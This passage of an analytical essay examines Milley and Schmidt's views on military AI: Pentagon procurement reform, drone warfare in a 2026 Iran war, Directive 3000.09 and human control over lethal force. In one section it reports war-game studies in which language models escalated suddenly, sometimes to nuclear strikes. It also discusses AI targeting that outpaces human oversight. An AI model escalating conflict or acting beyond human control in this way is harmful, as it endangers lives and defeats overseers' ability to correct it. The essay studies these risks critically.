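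The Pentagon has since adopted much of the advice on buying. President Trump ordered faster drone production in June 2025, and the next month Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumable supplies and let colonels buy them directly. In August 2025 he ended the joint requirements system, and in November he put new portfolio executives in charge of groups of weapons programmes, with more power to move money between them. An AI strategy followed in January 2026. Scharre reports that it set up a monthly board to waive rules that slow the use of AI and requires officials who refuse a request for data to justify the refusal within seven days. More than a million people in the department have used its AI models, so the essay's claim that the military "has not yet embraced artificial intelligence" is out of date.

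These reforms speed up decisions, but factories are harder to speed up. On 10 April 2026 the Pentagon announced a $4.76 billion contract to accelerate production of Patriot air-defence missiles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). Short contracts suit drones and software, where designs change quickly, but not missiles. They would probably make missile production harder to expand, because a company won't build a new production line without years of promised orders. In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin instead reached a seven-year agreement to raise output of the newest Patriot missile from about 600 a year to 2,000.

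### Schmidt's stake in the remedies

The essay discloses, right after its passage on start-ups, that Schmidt "has been a longtime investor in defense technology companies". His role went beyond investing. Forbes had reported in January 2024 that he was building White Stork, a company meant to make AI-guided attack drones. In July 2025 Swift Beat, a drone company he leads, agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones. Another of his ventures, Project Eagle, developed the Merops, a small drone that hunts other drones. The total value of these interests does not appear to be public.

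Bay also warned readers about Schmidt's commercial interests, though he seems to have meant Google's AI projects. The drone companies are a more direct conflict, because the Pentagon would buy more of what they make if it followed the essay's advice. That is a reason for caution about the demand that new companies get a "far more equal" share of contracts, for which the essay gives little evidence beyond Ukraine's start-ups and a general claim that such companies are more innovative. The conflict is no reason to doubt what the essay reports from Ukraine, which others can check.

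### What the 2026 war with Iran showed

On NPR, Schmidt had asked how the United States would deal with "a thousand cheap drones coming over one of our bases". It faced drone attacks in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. By Scharre's figures, Iran launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region. These attacks killed seven American service members and damaged several radars.

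The defence worked much of the time but was expensive. Simkins (2026), in *'Noticeable shift in warfare'*, gives a cost ratio of 114 to 1 for a Patriot missile against a Shahed, which matches Scharre's prices of $4 million and $35,000. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks. In September the Congressional Budget Office put the war's cost at about $38 billion and found that the war had used up two-thirds of American missile interceptors, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*. The money is about 4% of a year's defence budget. The missing interceptors matter more. POGO's *The American Military's Center of Gravity* cites research predicting a "window of vulnerability" in the western Pacific lasting several years.

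This strongly supports the essay's warning about cheap attacks, with two qualifications. First, Iran's missiles, which cost much more than Shaheds, did some of the worst damage. They destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft, one of only 16 the Air Force had, and hit five refuelling tankers. Second, defence is getting cheaper too. A Merops costs about $15,000, so two of them cost less than one $35,000 Shahed. If a Shahed costs $7,000, as some recent estimates suggest, the attacker still has a cost advantage, but it is about 2 to 1 per shot instead of 114 to 1. Boot writes that some Ukrainian interceptor drones cost as little as $1,000 and that Ukraine shoots down more than 90% of the Shaheds Russia fires at it. The Gulf states turned to Kyiv for this expertise during the war.

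The fighting gave less support to the idea that the best jets no longer decide wars. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, and the Hoover Institution credits traditional air power (carriers, bases and planes) with significantly degrading Iran's arsenal. Milley and Schmidt had endorsed the view that the era of "shock and awe" campaigns was over. The United States could still mount one in 2026, but it did not topple Iran's government or secure its enriched uranium, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, causing a global energy crisis. Milley's rule that technology alone does not win wars describes this outcome better than any of the essay's claims about drones.

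AI made the bombing faster. The Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, helped planners choose and rank targets. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models in battle. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the pace in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day and notes that the Air Force is aiming for 1,000 an hour. He argues that strategic bombing still failed, as it had before AI. The war supports half of the essay's central forecast, because algorithms mattered a great deal but the Americans used them largely to direct crewed aircraft.

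By autumn the ceasefire looked fragile. On 10 November, as President Trump considered resuming the war, Park (2026) found in *Munition Inventories* that some American munition stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

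## Human control over lethal force

Milley wants the American armed forces to adopt AI faster than their rivals, and he wants people to keep control of decisions to kill. He has spoken less about human control than about robots, and more hesitantly. He also tends not to distinguish what American policy is from what he thinks it should be.

### What Milley has said

In June 2023, while still in office, Milley told NPR that the United States keeps humans in the decision-making loop. He was describing government policy. He also said AI raised ethical, legal and policy issues that governments still had to resolve, and he cited earlier arms control measures as a precedent for limiting its use in war.

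In October 2023, days after retiring, Milley told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the military would probably have optimised AI for command and control within 10 to 15 years. When the interviewer asked whether AI could make war more likely, he replied, "It could. It actually could," Fox News reported.

Milley gave his own preference in July 2024, at the event where he forecast that a third of the military would be robotic. "I lean toward humans in the loop," he said, according to Axios, adding that people would have to come to grips with the question over the next decade or so. Ceder reports that he also restated the policy, this time as a rule that a human must always be involved and in charge when military robots use lethal munitions. He said the reason for the policy is that people have an ethical framework and technology has no morality. He then said one could imagine a robot that made its own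 decisions, and asked, "Is that something the world wants?"

Milley and Schmidt use firmer language in their *Foreign Affairs* essay, published a month later, writing that the United States must keep its military AI "under human command". Command requires less than approval of each attack, since an officer who launches a weapon and never sees its target still commands it. Milley has therefore endorsed human command without reservation, but has only leaned towards human approval of each attack. It is unclear whether his view has changed since.

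### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Milley was describing Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect less than five months before the NPR interview. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

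The directive permits both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile fired at one column is semi-autonomous, while a drone launched to hunt for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

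Most autonomous weapons must pass an extra review, in which three senior officials approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. One of them is the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who was Milley's deputy. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator for new input. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need the review, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits.

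Public descriptions of the policy are often stricter than its text. Axios, for example, wrote that the policy requires a human to pull the trigger. Kathleen Hicks, who signed the directive, was more careful in 2023, saying there is "always a human responsible for the use of force" (Geo News, *Gen Mark Milley warns US against dangers of military AI going rogue*, 2023). A person can be responsible for an attack without having approved it. Milley's phrase "involved and in charge" is close to what the directive provides, but his phrase "in the loop" is misleading if it means that a human approves each attack.

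Milley could argue in his defence that the loop includes whatever one chooses to count as part of it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, compares this to adaptive cruise control. A driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just the car's speed and distance. By the same reasoning, an officer who orders a drone to launch is in the loop if the order counts as part of the decision. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, sees this as a reason to drop the phrase "in the loop", because it sets no minimum for what the person must do. He proposes "meaningful human control" as the standard, which people would establish at several stages, from development to use. He also quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in February 2024 that he did not think it was "possible anymore" to keep a human in the loop for every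 autonomous decision.

### Lavender and the exchange with Karp

Human approval means little if it is too quick. Milley and Schmidt's example is Lavender, an AI program the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza before bombing their homes. They cite a report in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that people spent just 20 seconds authorising each attack.

That figure comes from anonymous Israeli officers, and the magazine reported that they used the time mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, Lavender had a human in the loop for every attack and so met the standard Milley leans towards. The targets were at home with their families, so the speed of the enemy didn't force anyone to decide in 20 seconds.

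Breaking Defense's *Can tech reduce civilian deaths in conflict?* (2024) adds that, according to the officers, commanders had defined a legitimate target broadly and accepted a high number of civilian deaths. It also describes a conference in Washington that May where Milley disagreed with Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces. Both men supported Israel's campaign. Karp said technology should be able to reduce civilian deaths drastically and called how to do this "a tech problem".

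Milley replied that the public's most dangerous misconception was that "wonder weapons" could make war painless. He accepted that precise attacks were possible, and joked that an enemy could use his smartwatch, phone and Fitbit to work out which chair he was sitting in. But he expected wars to move into cities as the world's population does, and said this would make high civilian losses unavoidable. David Cohen, then deputy director of the CIA, was more hopeful because AI had helped to hit targets precisely in Ukraine, though he conceded that this had mostly happened in open country.

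Karp is right that better sensors can reduce mistakes if the rules stay the same. But commanders decide how many civilian deaths to accept, and software that finds targets faster lets them apply a permissive rule more often. The Gaza reports support Milley on this point. In his essay with Schmidt, Milley is more optimistic than he was in May. They write that the automation of war "could prove essential to saving civilian lives", although they concede that the casualty rates in Gaza and Ukraine cast doubt on the idea that wars are becoming less deadly.

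### Whether approval costs too much time

Milley's emphasis on a faster OODA loop makes every human approval a cost, but how large a cost depends on the kind of attack.

For planned air strikes, the problem is mostly staffing. At the Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour, ten minutes of checking per target would keep about 167 people busy at any moment, a small number for the Pentagon. Each strike would start ten minutes later, but that rarely matters for a bridge or a factory. Extra staff don't help when a single decision has to be quick. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers its last 300 metres in ten seconds, and if the enemy jams its radio link, nobody can approve the strike.

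One reply is that commanders can approve a plan in advance, so that nobody has to ask during the attack. But the information gets old. A missile launcher may have left, or a family may have come home. Supervision avoids this because a person watches the attack and steps in only when something goes wrong. But it needs the same radio link, and people are poor at overruling a machine that is usually right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries supervised by human crews shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

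At the May conference Schmidt suggested limiting the target and the area. A person could send an armed drone to search a "bounded and precise area" for one type of lawful target and let the software decide when it had found one. That would work best at sea or on an emptied front line, and much less well in a crowded city, where Milley expects most future battles. Directive 3000.09 already requires limits of time and area but sets no maximum for either, so a commander could in theory choose a whole front for a week. Schmidt thought the arrangement would work "until war speeds up" but admitted nobody had a good answer to the shrinking time for decisions.

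Milley's two positions are easiest to reconcile if AI saves time mainly before the decision. He told the conference that the potentially decisive advantage was processing huge amounts of data faster than the enemy. If software cuts the planning of an attack from six hours to ten minutes, a commander can spend another ten minutes on judgement and still finish far sooner than before. But an enemy with the same software could skip those extra ten minutes, and under Milley's own theory, being faster than the enemy is what counts. He hasn't said how much speed he would give up to keep human approval.

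### The Minab strike and the September hearing

In the opening hours of the U.S. war with Iran, a deadly strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI systems in the attack, according to Defense One.

A yes would not show that AI caused the strike, because an outdated map or a tired analyst can also put a school on a target list, and a no would not settle the wider issue. American commanders have repeatedly said that AI supports but does not control the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it (Task & Purpose, *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*). If American forces hit the school and that assurance is accurate, a person approved the strike, and the human approval step did not prevent it.

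On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. They said that AI now does more to identify and recommend targets, and that it leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Directive 3000.09 covers this kind of software poorly. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that the Pentagon still takes "autonomous weapon system" to mean the drone or munition, even though the software behind it increasingly chooses the target. They want the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets by itself. They also want to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop," so they aren't asking for less autonomy. Their definition would still exclude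 a program like Lavender, which recommends targets for a person to approve. DiNapoli also finds a gap in the rules on the Pentagon's use of AI to develop targets.

### False alarms and war games

Milley didn't tell *60 Minutes* how AI might make war more likely, but he and Schmidt suggest two ways in their essay. A machine could mistake something harmless for an attack, or it could choose to escalate.

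Milley and Schmidt cite a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Milley and Schmidt worry that in future no human might be there to check. The case is a good argument for delay, but Petrov couldn't launch anything. His job was to report to superiors, who might also have doubted the warning. People also make this kind of mistake under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

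The evidence for escalation is weaker. Milley and Schmidt write that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were more prone than human players to escalate suddenly in war games, even to nuclear war. They name no study, but the companies match those in an experiment that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in January 2024. In it, copies of a single language model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from a list of actions from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, though nuclear strikes were rare. No humans played, so the experiment can't support the essay's comparison with human players.

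Max Lamparth and colleagues did make that comparison in 2024, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China and more than 200 national security experts. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. These results support a milder version of the warning. The models in both studies are also long out of date, and newer ones are far more capable, though not necessarily more cautious.

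### The essay's controls and the talks with China

Milley and Schmidt want American military AI to distinguish military from civilian targets and the armed forces to test it continuously in real conditions. They also want Washington to press other countries to adopt similar procedures. If a country refuses, they want Washington to use economic restrictions to limit its military AI.

A tank is fairly easy to identify as a target. A fighter without a uniform is much harder to identify, and even a perfect camera image may not be enough. Testing depends on money and staff, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

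The proposed restrictions conflict with the essay's description of drones as cheap and mostly Chinese-made, because the United States can't keep such drones from a determined buyer. It has more influence over advanced chips and the largest AI models, so restrictions might slow a rival's work on planning software while doing little to limit cheap autonomous weapons.

Milley and Schmidt put more hope in talks with China. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI risks, and officials held the first talks in Geneva in May 2024. Milley and Schmidt thought even a shared vocabulary would be a start, and compared it to Cold War nuclear safety measures. They expected both powers to want to keep such weapons from terrorists and other states. The nuclear comparison is weak on verification, since inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from a drone's shape whether its software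 needs a person's permission to fire.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The status of the talks since Biden left office is less clear. President Trump's main order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't mention them. It accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and calls for a strategy to counter foreign AI threats alongside allies. In 2023 Milley similarly said that adversaries did not necessarily share the American policy. But his 2024 essay reported that Beijing forbids AI systems to make choices in live situations, though it might change that policy.

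### The dispute with Anthropic and the new directive

In 2026 the Pentagon also fought one of its suppliers over limits on autonomous weapons. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge temporarily blocked both measures. The government said it would appeal. In April, Defense One reported signs that the tension was easing, as the National Security Agency had received access to a new Anthropic model and Trump said the company was "shaping up".

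"Any lawful use" allows a great deal, because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons. The main restraint is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than the government's rules. The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the country fights. It would also be dangerous if a supplier could switch off a system during a war. But refusing beforehand to supply a model for a particular use is different, because the Pentagon can look for another supplier, and the company may know better than its customer where the model fails. The essay gives no clear guidance on the dispute, because it calls for both strict controls on military AI and closer use of technology companies.

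Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 takes the Pentagon's side. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* connects this clause directly to the dispute. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for lawful use and requires AI to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop.

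The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy Milley described, but that may soon change because the memorandum also calls for annual reviews.

Congress may set its own limits. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, the bill would require ways for people to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, records of how the weapons chose their targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither the memorandum nor the Senate bill, as Liang describes it, requires a person to approve each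 attack.
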